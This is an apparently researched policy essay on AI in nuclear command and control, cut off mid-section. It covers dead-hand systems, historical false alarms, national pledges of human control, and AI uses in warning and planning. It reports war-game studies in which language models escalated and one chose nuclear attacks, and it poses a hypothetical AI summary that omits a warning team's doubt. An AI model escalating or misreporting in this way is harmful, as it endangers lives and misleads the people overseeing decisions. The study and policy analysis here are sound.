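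Supporters of military AI often agree. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Robert Peters (2026) wants AI models to estimate how China would react to American strikes, but says that responsible nuclear powers cannot leave the launch decision to a computer. Christopher Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state, expects leaders to refuse to do so, though he acknowledges in New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* that Perimeter is a historical counterexample.

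Perimeter is only a partial counterexample if officers made the final decision. But it does expose a gap in Singer's argument from vanity, because a leader who will not share power while alive may still want to control what happens after his death. From 1957 to 1968, American standing orders called for full retaliation if the president died. Those orders went to people, but they show that leaders will decide on a nuclear response in advance when they fear that nobody will be able to give the order later. An autocrat who distrusts his generals might prefer to give such orders to a machine.

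Singer's other evidence is also weaker than it looks. A military would be unlikely to advertise for software to launch its nuclear weapons, so the absence of such requests in published Chinese documents is weak evidence. Public outrage would deter an American president from openly proposing a dead hand, but the Soviet Union built one in secret. It still seems very unlikely that a government would give a computer standing authority to start a nuclear war. It is easier to imagine a government preparing automatic retaliation and keeping it switched off until a crisis, because the Soviet Union came close to doing that and Lowther and McGiffin propose it. Such a system would run automatically only during high tension, when a false alarm would be most dangerous.

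### Five false alarms

Much of the case against automation comes from history. Nathan Orlando's article in the April–May 2026 issue of *Survival* discusses what the journal's publisher, IISS (2026), calls the crucial role of human judgement in averting nuclear use. Five false alarms are the best-known evidence.

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar at Thule, Greenland, picked up echoes from the moon as it rose over Norway. The radar's designers had not programmed the computer to discard them, and displays at NORAD indicated a large Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty. Roy Slemon, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York, which made an attack that day hard to believe, and no missiles landed.

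On 9 November 1979, someone accidentally fed a test scenario of a Soviet attack into NORAD's live warning system, and screens at several command posts showed it as real. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, the latter without him on board. According to CSIS, officers compared the warning with data from the early-warning radars, which had detected nothing. The check took about six minutes.

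On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip worth less than a dollar corrupted the routine messages between NORAD and other command posts. Screens showed missile numbers that kept changing and differed between posts. Duty officers doubted the warning because the pattern made no sense and the sensors had detected nothing, but bomber crews had already started their engines. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, writes in his memoirs that President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, once got a night-time call reporting 2,200 incoming missiles. Just before he was due to telephone the president, he got another call saying it was a false alarm. Historians disagree about whether this happened in 1979 or 1980.

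On 26 September 1983, at the Serpukhov-15 command centre near Moscow, the new Soviet satellite warning system reported one American missile launch and then four more. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to begin a war with only five missiles. He also did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed any launch. The alarm came at a tense time, less than four weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner.

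On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket whose path resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. It was a research rocket launched from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, and officers activated his nuclear briefcase. Further tracking showed the rocket flying away from Russia. Specialists disagree about whether Yeltsin came close to a decision.

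In each case the first report was wrong, and people found out before anyone launched. CSIS's claim that the machines' warnings would have led to nuclear war if officers had followed protocol is an overstatement, at least for the American alarms. The protocol in 1979 was to compare one sensor with another, and no American procedure launched missiles without an order from the president. The alarms show what could have happened if a computer had launched missiles automatically on the first report.

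People also caused some of these alarms, by feeding the test scenario into the live system and by failing to pass on the Norwegian notice. If the launch were automated, people could still make such mistakes when writing the software, testing it or entering notices of research rockets, but no one would be in place to catch them before a launch.

How much Petrov's decision mattered is disputed. He had no authority to launch weapons, and his report would have gone to senior officers who had other sources of information. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that no single person could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a launch required confirmation from several systems. That may be right, though Russia had an interest in making its procedures look safe. A false report of an attack would at least have used up minutes and put pressure on nervous leaders. Petrov's case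 is good evidence that a person can spot an error that a satellite system misses, but weaker evidence that he prevented a nuclear war.

The record of false alarms is also biased, because if one had led to a nuclear war, there might be nobody left to record it. The record therefore exaggerates how reliably people catch false alarms. And since none of the alarms was a real attack, an officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have a perfect score. The cases show that people can recognise false alarms, but not how often the same people would dismiss a warning of a real attack.

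Vaddi, the former American arms control official, told ChinaTalk that decades of attention to safety have made such alarms much less likely, though not impossible. The Irregular Warfare Center argues, however, that new military AI systems shorten the time between detection and decision, and so remove the margin Petrov had.

### What an alarm is worth

How much to trust an alarm depends on how reliable the sensors are and on how likely an attack was before the alarm, which statisticians call the prior. The Thule computer's 99.9% certainty therefore did not mean a 99.9% chance of war.

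The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If *p* is the chance of an attack on a given day, Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real:

chance of attack given an alarm = 0.99*p* ÷ (0.99*p* + 0.0001 × (1 − *p*))

Counting the alarms over a million days makes the result easier to see.

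| Chance of attack on a given day | Real attacks in a million days | Real attacks detected | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1 | 0.99 | 100 | about 1% |
| One in a thousand | 1,000 | 990 | 99.9 | about 91% |

An alarm from the same sensors is much stronger evidence of an attack in a crisis than in quiet times, when it means almost nothing. CSIS asks what confidence threshold would be acceptable for a nuclear decision, 95% or 99%. Setting a threshold for the sensor's accuracy is not enough, because even if a detector catches 99% of attacks, 99 out of 100 of its alarms can still be false.

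A second sensor helps a lot if it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose, again with invented figures, that radar also detects 99% of real attacks and wrongly confirms only one false satellite alarm in a thousand. In quiet times, radar confirmation would raise the chance that a satellite alarm is real from 1% to about 91%. But if the two sensors share a weakness, and the second wrongly confirms half of the false alarms, the chance only reaches about 2%. In 1979 several command posts showed the same attack because they were all displaying the same false data. Lowther and McGiffin's requirement that several algorithms agree has the same limitation, because different programs that read the same satellite image may all mistake sunlight for a rocket. Lowther and McGiffin also want to keep radar as an independent check, but radar detects the newer weapons late.

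A 91% probability that an attack is real would not be enough to determine whether a leader should launch. Launching would still carry a 9% chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake, and launching before the attack lands saves missiles, not the people under the incoming warheads. If enough submarines will survive to retaliate, a leader loses little by waiting and can demand near-certainty, but a leader who believes that waiting will destroy the ability to retaliate may consider 91% enough. If Perimeter worked as its builders claimed, it made Soviet leaders more willing to wait.

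### Does a person have a better prior?

Any program that judges whether an alarm is real needs a prior probability of attack. A person has to supply that probability or choose the data from which the program calculates it. In the American proposal, the president would turn on automatic mode when an attack already seemed possible, which is like moving from the first row of the table above to the second. If the crisis eased an hour later, somebody would have to remember to turn automatic mode off.

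Some of what people did in the five alarms would be easy to program. For example, Petrov's observation that five missiles were too few for a real attack is a simple rule. If only one real attack in a hundred would involve so few missiles, while false alarms usually show that few, the rule cuts the chance of an attack in the second row from 91% to about 9%. A computer could apply the rule faster and more consistently than Petrov, but it would also treat a real attack as a probable false alarm if a clever enemy opened with five missiles.

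Slemon's question is harder to program because nobody had listed Khrushchev's travel plans as missile-warning data. Engineers could add the whereabouts of foreign leaders, but they cannot list everything that might make an attack more or less plausible. O'Brien contrasts this with the board game Go, at which computers beat the best humans. A Go program always has the position of every piece. In a nuclear crisis, an adversary may feed false information to the sensors, fighting may destroy satellites and data links, and the loss of data may itself look like the start of an attack. O'Brien concedes that people would struggle as well, but sees no sign that a computer would do better.

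People's priors can also be badly wrong. Petrov, who had trained as an engineer, later said that colleagues with a purely military education would probably have reported an attack. If so, the Soviet estimate that night depended on who was on duty, whereas a program would at least have given the same answer on every shift. Machine learning might also be better than people at recognising patterns in the sensor data. But no missile attack of this kind has ever happened, so there are no examples to learn from, and nobody can check whether a program or an officer better judges how likely one is.

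People have an advantage over a program because they can look for evidence nobody planned for, by telephoning another command post or asking where the enemy's leader is. But this takes time, and a president with six minutes, most of which the warning teams have already used, can do little of it. The president may end up relying on the same prior and the same sensors as the program would.

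## What have nuclear-armed states promised about human control?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people will keep control over nuclear use, but their promises differ. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, collects statements by the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. It lists none by Israel or North Korea. The seven have not agreed on a definition of human control and are not negotiating one.

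### The seven governments' words

In January 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that key states affirm that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Britain made a promise of this kind in June 2022, when its defence AI strategy guaranteed "human political control of our nuclear weapons" regardless of how the country used AI.

Two months later the United States, Britain and France gave more detail in a joint paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement that recognises those three, Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states. They promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The US Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 kept most of this wording but replaced "human control and involvement" with a human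 "in the loop". It also specified that the promise covered decisions to start and to end nuclear use.

China's promise is narrower. On 16 November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They did not mention informing or executing that decision. In a white paper on arms control a year later, China called for people to take the ultimate responsibility and for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control, to prevent unauthorised actions. This wording covers the weapons themselves, but still not the information a leader uses to decide.

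India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". Pakistan, in a submission to the United Nations, supported "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" and urged all nuclear-weapon states to do the same. Pakistan also joined the United States, Britain and France in backing the *Blueprint for Action*, the outcome of a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea. The *Blueprint* repeats the broader Western wording about informing and executing.

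Russia assured the 2026 NPT Review Conference that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" and that the country's highest leaders exercise strict oversight. In December 2024 it had objected to terms such as "meaningful human control" and "forms and degree of human involvement" in international agreements, because international law does not define them. Russia's own phrase "the field of nuclear weapons" is also undefined, and could mean anything from launching a weapon to scheduling its maintenance.

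France's report to the same conference referred to the 2022 paper. In its report, the Trump administration kept the phrase "informing and executing" and promised a human in the loop "in all cases", whether the president decides to start nuclear use or to end it, but dropped the words "all actions critical to". A government lawyer could read the change as strengthening or weakening the promise. "In all cases" allows no exceptions, but the new text no longer requires a person for each critical action, so one officer somewhere in the process might be enough. The conference ended in May without a consensus, and the promises remain separate national statements.

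The US Congress passed its own version in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. The section says that AI "should not compromise" the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions". This policy is looser than a ban, but it is the only one of these commitments that the fact sheet traces to a statute.

### What the words cover

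The pledges differ in whether they cover the decision itself, the information behind it or its execution. If a president ordered a strike and software then launched the missiles with no crews involved, that would be consistent with the Biden–Xi statement, because a human would have made the decision. It would violate the 2022 paper, which calls for human control of the execution, and the principle in section 1638, which requires a person to act to carry out the order.

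The narrower pledges do not clearly rule out an American dead hand either. In Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode, software would match an attack to a response that the president had chosen beforehand. A supporter could argue that the president had already made the decision, while an opponent could argue that the decision includes judging whether the attack is real. If crews still turned their keys when the system gave the order, the execution would even involve positive human action. Automatic mode is much harder to reconcile with the 2022 wording, because detecting and identifying the attack is surely critical to informing a decision to retaliate, and no person would do it unless the algorithms disagreed.

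Errors in the information are the harder case, since everything after them can look like proper human control. In a hypothetical case, satellite data indicate five incoming missiles. The warning team reports that radar has not confirmed them and that sunlight may have caused a false reading. An AI program summarizes this report and several others for the president, including the number of missiles and the time to impact but leaving out the team's doubt. The president orders a strike, officers transmit the order and crews turn their keys.

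The pledges this breaks depend partly on whether anyone checked the summary. The table compares a summary that went straight to the president with one that an officer approved without opening the original report.

| Pledge | Nobody checked the summary | An officer approved it unread |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Broken | Arguably broken: a person was involved but controlled little |
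| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Broken | Probably kept, since a person authorised the summary |
| US report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Open to argument, since people did write the original warning | Probably kept |
| Section 1638 | Kept | Kept |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Kept | Kept |
| China's white paper, 2025 | Kept: the launch was authorised | Kept |
| India's statement, 2026 | Kept | Kept |
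| Pakistan's submission | Depends on what "meaningful" requires | Depends on what "meaningful" requires |
| Russia's report, 2026 | Probably kept: the leader's judgment was decisive | Probably kept |

Even the verdict of "broken" is right only if writing the summary was an action "critical to informing" the president. A government could deny this and call the summary a convenience, since the full report was available to anybody who asked. But hardly anybody would ask with only a few minutes to decide. Pakistan's position is stricter than its row suggests, because the *Blueprint* it endorsed also covers informing.

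In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), director Daryl Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "integral" to the command's mission and help it interpret "vast data streams". This does not show that AI writes anything a president would read in a crisis. But if AI mainly affects the information used in the nuclear launch sequence, a promise that covers only the decision will not cover most of AI's effects.

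### Did the American prohibition of 2024 survive?

For a time, the United States had an internal rule that made its 2022 public promise an instruction to government agencies. In October 2024 the White House published a framework on AI in national security alongside Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. The framework's list of prohibited uses of AI included removing a human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

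On 5 June 2026, President Trump replaced NSM-25 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds NSM-25 and "associated guidance". NSPM-11 does not name the framework, but the White House had issued the framework with NSM-25 to govern the same systems, so the rescission very probably covers it and the prohibition in its 2024 form has lapsed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting speed of adoption first.

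The public text never mentions nuclear weapons, so readers cannot tell from it whether anything has replaced the old prohibition. Trump ordered a new policy on the governance of AI in national security systems and a classified annex, both due within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. He also ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Any of these documents could contain the old prohibition, but if it is in the annex, the public would not know.

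The general standard in NSPM-11 is weaker than the old nuclear rule. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This standard is close to having a human on the loop. If an AI system's summary reaches a president six minutes before impact, corrective action might come too late.

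Two American commitments survive NSPM-11. One is section 1638, which a presidential memorandum cannot repeal. The other is the administration's promise to keep a human in the loop, which it made to foreign governments at the NPT conference only weeks before Trump signed the memorandum. But the statute's clause on human action concerns execution, and the promise is a statement of policy. The United States has publicly promised to keep a human in the loop for the information that reaches the president, but no public rule clearly puts that promise into effect.

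### The votes at the United Nations

Mexico tried to turn these promises into a common standard. In resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demanded that states maintain human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies stating that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to voluntarily tell other states how they carry out those policies. The resolution does not bind states.

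The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), so the other three, China, India and Pakistan, must have abstained.

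The votes are awkward for the United States, Britain and France because the resolution refers approvingly to the Biden–Xi statement and to the British and French version of the 2022 promise. Australia, an American ally, gave the resolution's support for these commitments as one reason for voting in favour.

Russia explained its vote most fully, as the United Nations' transcript of the *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) records. Its delegate gave several reasons:

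- Nuclear uses of AI belong in a wider discussion of strategic stability, and mainly among states that have nuclear weapons.
- The resolution was premature, because states share no definition of AI or of human control.
- Without agreed terms, any commitment would be speculative and open to varied interpretations.

The complaint about definitions is fair, as the table above shows, but it is a poor reason to oppose the resolution, which calls on states to develop common understandings. Russia also made its own promise to the NPT conference a few months later without defining its terms.

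The American, British and French reasons are less clear. The US delegate referred the committee to a joint explanation that France had given for the three countries, covering several nuclear resolutions, according to the United Nations' transcript of the *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States objected more sharply to a companion resolution on military AI in general, saying the UN was moving towards "a global governance regime". It had supported a similar text a year earlier.

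Judging from the texts, the three governments may have disliked the resolution's scope. They had promised human control over certain actions, while the resolution calls for it over entire systems, including routine communications equipment. They may also have disliked its call to put their promises into practice and inform others about it, or its presentation of all this as an interim measure until nuclear weapons are eliminated. Their actual reasons may have been different.

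Israel and North Korea spoke in the committee the day before the vote, but about other drafts. Neither has publicly accepted the principle in a national statement or a UN vote. Voting against the resolution does not prove that either country wants a computer to launch its weapons, just as France's vote does not cancel its promise.

Some friendlier governments had doubts too. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between the risks and opportunities of AI. Switzerland voted in favour but complained that the text did not address what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons and was vague about follow-up. Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition in order to win over nuclear-weapon states, which still did not support the text.

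The resolution also put the subject on the 2026 agenda. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reported that the First Committee approved a Japanese-led text on abolishing nuclear weapons in late October. Press coverage of the session does not show whether the committee voted again on AI in nuclear command. Agreement on conventional weapons is no easier. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reported that UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with a pledge to hold further discussions over the next two years.

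### Why nobody can check the promises

Nuclear arms control has mostly limited things that outsiders can count. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, let each country's inspectors count missiles and warheads at the other's bases until the treaty broke down. It expired in early 2026. Human control is harder to inspect because it depends on software and how people use it. A command post looks the same from a satellite whether an officer or a program interprets the warning data. Inspectors who examined the code would not know what a later update changed, and a government that showed rivals its warning software would be teaching them how to deceive it.

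It is also unclear what inspectors would examine. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), Su, Wan and colleagues at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) note that NC3 is opaque and differs from state to state. In China the term refers mainly to software and applications for technical command systems, while the American definition is much broader. States have also not defined which actions must stay under human oversight. One state may take human control to mean a human in the loop and another may take it to mean a human on the loop, and both could sincerely report that they had kept their promises.

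A government may not know whether it is keeping its promise. In the example of the dropped doubt, the computer log would record that an officer had approved the summary, but not whether the officer had read the original.

The pledges still have some use without verification. An official who objects to a new program can cite them, and a legislator can ask how the program complies. Section 1638 is probably the most useful for this, because Congress also controls funding. But a rival planning for the worst has little reason to rely on a promise it cannot check, particularly if it suspects the other side has automated its retaliation.

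### Making the promises operational

Su and colleagues propose that nuclear-armed states first identify which features of AI systems they find destabilising, then work out what human oversight requires for each nuclear function. They favour modest goals that states could reach soon, backed by safety standards and reliability tests. The work could take place at existing meetings, such as the summits on responsible military AI that produced the *Blueprint*. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) also calls for cooperative security agreements that turn the political principle into operational safeguards.

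For warning information, such a safeguard could be simple. States could agree that any AI summary for a leader must include the warning team's unaltered confidence rating and any disagreement between sensors, and that a named officer must compare the summary with the original report. The officer's check would take perhaps a minute that the president does not have. Copying the rating automatically would add no delay and would have preserved the doubt in the example.

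The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) recommends *fail-safe reviews*, which a country can adopt alone. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of nuclear and related systems, meant to make them as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Earlier reviews could assume that equipment behaves largely as designed, that testing can validate it, and that human judgment is central to decisions. AI may undermine all three assumptions. The people who build the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand the models, so a review would need both groups.

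Reviewers could examine the launch decision and the intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber operations that feed into it. To test the summary program, they could give it hundreds of realistic warning reports, each containing a doubt, and count how many doubts reach the final text. If the program dropped one doubt in a hundred, it would still have about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests without a mistake (0.99 to the power of 300 is roughly 0.05). So 300 clean results would give only fair confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, and only for reports like those in the test. A real attack or a new kind of false alarm might look quite different. The reviewers would also have to repeat the tests whenever the software changed.

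A fail-safe review is more likely to happen than inspections because it needs no treaty and reveals no code to a rival. It would mainly reassure the government that commissioned it. That government could publish the date, the scope and the general findings, but other states would have to trust that the reviewers were independent and had seen everything.

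## How does AI affect a nuclear decision that a person still makes?

AI that helps detect an attack, interpret intelligence, prepare options or keep communications working can shape a president's decision without making it. AI can also change the situation the president faces, for example by helping an enemy find submarines that would otherwise survive to retaliate.

### How far has the US military gone?

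General Anthony Cotton, then commander of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", in a statement that Hays (2026) quotes in *On the Precipice*. (In machine learning, a program works out its own rules from data.) Cotton promised that AI would remain "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans" and repeated the 2022 pledge to keep a human in the loop. He also said the command needed more data scientists and spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap" towards adopting AI in nuclear systems, which suggests that most of the work still lay ahead.

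A year later the head of the command called AI "integral" to its mission, but that does not show where AI is used in the launch sequence. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, writes that nobody outside government knows how any country uses AI for any specific task in nuclear command and control. The public examples he cites are peripheral to those tasks. In 2023 the Air Force chose an AI program to predict when equipment needs maintenance, and the Pentagon announced an AI system to watch the airspace over Washington.

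Two of the obstacles Hays describes probably slow the adoption of AI in NC3. Many parts of the system use analogue technology that engineers are only now replacing, and several organisations share responsibility for the modernisation, although the head of Strategic Command formally leads it. AI is therefore probably used more in analysis and maintenance than in the equipment that carries launch orders.

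### From spare parts to strike options

Lin lists six conditions that make a use of AI in nuclear forces less risky:

- Mistakes do little harm.
- Businesses already use something similar.
- People have time to check the output.
- There is a known right answer to check it against.
- The rest of the system can work without the AI.
- Something independent of the AI can limit the damage if it fails.

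He does not think anyone can add these up into a single score, but the more of them a use meets, the more sensible it is.

Predictive maintenance meets most of these conditions. A program looks for patterns in sensor readings and repair records that tend to come before a breakdown, so technicians can replace the part before it fails. If the program raises a false alarm, a working part is wasted. Missing a fault is worse, though ordinary inspections may still catch it. The risk grows if one program schedules maintenance for an entire missile force, because it would then miss the same kind of fault in many missiles.

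Digital communications equipment is faster and more resilient than the analogue equipment it replaces, but Hays warns that it brings new weaknesses, particularly to cyberattack and radio interference. AI could detect an intruder on the network or reroute a message around a destroyed relay. Programs that detect intruders often learn what normal traffic looks like and flag anything unusual. But traffic at the start of a nuclear war would be unlike any recorded in peacetime, so the program might block a genuine order. Allowing only a person to disconnect a link would make this less likely, but it would also give a real intruder more time to do damage.

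AI is fairly well suited to planning before a war. Lin's example is finding the best flight path for a cruise missile. A program can compare far more routes than a planning staff can, and the staff have plenty of time to review the result. The difficulty is defining "best" for the program. A route that gives the missile the highest chance of arriving might cross a third country, or look to that country like an attack on it, and the program won't account for this unless someone has included it in the criteria.

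#### Warning and intelligence

In early warning, AI might distinguish a missile's exhaust from sunlight or a fire more quickly than today's software, or help resolve conflicting signals. But engineers have no real attacks to train it on, so they have to use test launches, space launches and simulations. A program trained on simulated attacks also learns the simulator's assumptions. If engineers then test it on more attacks from the same simulator, it can get an excellent score and still fail in a real attack.

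An enemy may also try to fool the program with decoys or false data. When the program is wrong, its operators may not be able to see why. Lin explains that an advanced machine-learning system stores what it has learned as a vast set of numbers, which people generally cannot turn into rules they understand. A warning officer can ask a colleague to explain a doubtful assessment, but may have no way to find out whether a program that displays "91% likely" responded to a rocket plume or a bright cloud.

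Lin argues that an AI system given all the early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the false alarm of November 1979 for a real attack, because the training tape that caused it realistically imitated everything the sensors would report. But that depends on where the system gets its data. It could have checked the warning radars, as the officers did, if it had been connected to them directly, but not if it read only the contaminated data at the command post. Giving the AI and the people checking it separate access to the original sensors would at least help.

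Intelligence analysts have too much material to read. AI could combine satellite images, intercepted messages and reports of troop movements, and estimate whether another state is preparing to attack. Lin considers judgments of intent a poor use of AI because there is no clear truth to test them against. AI could also count the same evidence several times. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a state is preparing an attack, and that a certain kind of report is five times as likely if it is. A single report raises the chance to about 0.5%. Three independent reports would raise it to about 11%. If all three reports come from the same person, the right answer is still about 0.5%, but a program without that information will treat them as independent and give 11%. Human analysts make this mistake too, but they can call each other to ask where a report came from.

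#### Advice to the leader

Preparing strike options is the use of AI closest to the decision. A program could list possible responses to an attack, estimate casualties and predict how the enemy would react. Lin imagines a fully automated chain that starts with satellite and radar data and ends with a confident recommendation to the national leader. The leader would still be a human in the loop, but would have no basis for a decision except what the AI system supplied, and automation bias would make disagreement even less likely. A program that only lists options would also limit the leader, though to a smaller degree, because someone with six minutes to decide is unlikely to think of an option the list left out.

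AI could also strengthen human control. The American personnel reliability programme looks for signs of trouble such as debt, drug use or security violations. Lin suggests that software could sort through this information continuously and flag cases for people to review. Software could also check identities at the door, for example by recognising how a person walks. These tasks serve the "never" half of the always/never problem. A mistaken flag leads to an unpleasant interview for an officer but does not start a war.

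### Does better information buy time?

The most hopeful argument for AI in nuclear systems is that it will give leaders longer to think. AI can shorten the time people spend comparing reports and preparing a briefing, though not the time radar takes to confirm a launch. If software cut the comparing and briefing from five minutes to three, the president would have two more minutes, which is a lot when the total is less than ten.

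But the extra time helps only if the president uses it to deliberate. Planners could instead demand quicker orders because processing is quicker, particularly if they fear that the enemy has sped up too. Cotton's phrase about accelerating human decision-making could mean either more time to deliberate or quicker orders.

The argument is stronger for the days and weeks before a crisis. If AI helps analysts notice early that a rival is moving warheads out of storage, diplomats may have a week to find out why. AI can also reassure a government by helping it see that its rival's bombers are parked and unarmed. The government then has less reason to believe a sudden alarm, just as Khrushchev's presence in New York made the 1960 warning hard to believe. In Bayesian terms, good intelligence improves the prior, which can matter more than a slightly better sensor.

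How much this matters also depends on a country's nuclear forces. Lin points out that a country worried about launching on a false warning could get rid of its missiles in fixed silos, which create the pressure to launch. He takes no position on whether the United States should. Without these missiles, saving a minute or two on checking a warning would matter much less.

### Submarines, mobile missiles and the pressure to strike early

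The same ability to watch a rival's forces can frighten the rival. Submarines and missiles on trucks are hard to destroy because they are hard to find. If AI combined with better sensors could locate them, an enemy might hope to destroy them all before they could fire. Lin gives submarines as an example of how AI can raise the risk of nuclear war without being used in a country's own command system.

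An attacker would need to be almost certain of destroying each mobile launcher. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each one. On average five would survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 would be about 0.6% (0.95 to the power of 100). Even at 99% per launcher, the chance of destroying them all would be only about 37%. One surviving launcher can destroy a city, so most leaders would not attack at those odds.

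This calculation assumes that each launcher escapes or fails to escape independently. If AI detected a feature shared by every launcher, such as the radio traffic of its escort vehicles, the whole force could become visible at once, and its owner would not know. Leaders may therefore lose confidence in their ability to retaliate well before an enemy can take it away. They could respond by building more missiles, keeping them on higher alert, giving local commanders authority to fire, or planning to launch on warning. The last two in particular weaken control by the national leadership.

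There are reasons to doubt that the oceans will become transparent soon. Lin notes that AI cannot overcome the laws of physics or create facts out of nothing. If a submarine leaves no detectable trace at a given distance, no program can find it from that distance. Navies can also use AI to hide submarines, by choosing quieter routes or making decoys more convincing. Mobile missiles on land look more exposed, since satellites can photograph roads.

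*Left of launch* operations cause a related problem. They try to stop a missile from taking off by hacking its launch system, jamming its communications, sabotaging its parts or bombing it on the ground. The name comes from a timeline of a missile's flight, on which everything before the launch lies to the left. AI could help with these operations by finding software weaknesses or tracking launchers. They are attractive, especially against a country with few missiles, and a cyberattack that kills nobody may look much safer than an air raid.

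A leader who suspects that the country's missiles may soon stop working has a reason to use them now. Even spying can create this fear, because a country that finds an intruder in its missile network may not be able to tell whether the intruder came to gather information or to disable the missiles. Lin describes a similar danger in space, where an AI system with authority to make non-nuclear attacks on satellites might destroy some that guide conventional weapons. If the same satellites also support nuclear forces, the other side could mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack. This could happen even if a person controlled every nuclear decision on the side that deployed the AI.

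All this is theoretical and depends on how frightened leaders would act. But it is a good reason to consider more than who gives the launch order when judging AI's effect on nuclear risk.

### Language models in simulated crises

Since 2024, researchers have placed *large language models* in imaginary crises to study how AI might advise leaders. These models power chatbots such as ChatGPT and produce text using patterns learned from enormous amounts of writing.

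Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, ran one of the first large experiments. In each run, copies of the same model played eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day a country could send messages and choose up to three actions from 27 kinds, which ranged from opening peace talks to a full nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three starting situations (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack), for 150 runs in all. They scored every action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

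All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a clear tendency to de-escalate later. Some runs had sudden jumps in escalation that the researchers could not predict. Every model also built up its armed forces. Nuclear attacks made up about 7% of the actions of GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the training that makes chatbots safer and more obedient. It justified one attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% or less of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never chose one.

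Militaries are unlikely to ask GPT-4-Base for advice, and all these models are now old. Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof of concept and warned that their instructions probably affected the results. For example, they had given some countries conflicting goals.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few of these studies to compare language models with people. National-security experts and models played the same two-move crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options, and agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers asked for a team's decision directly or first had the model write out a discussion among the team's members. The simulated members barely interacted, and giving them different backgrounds and preferences did not make them behave like different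 people, so a leader who wanted to hear real disagreement among advisers would not get it from such a discussion.

#### Payne's tournament

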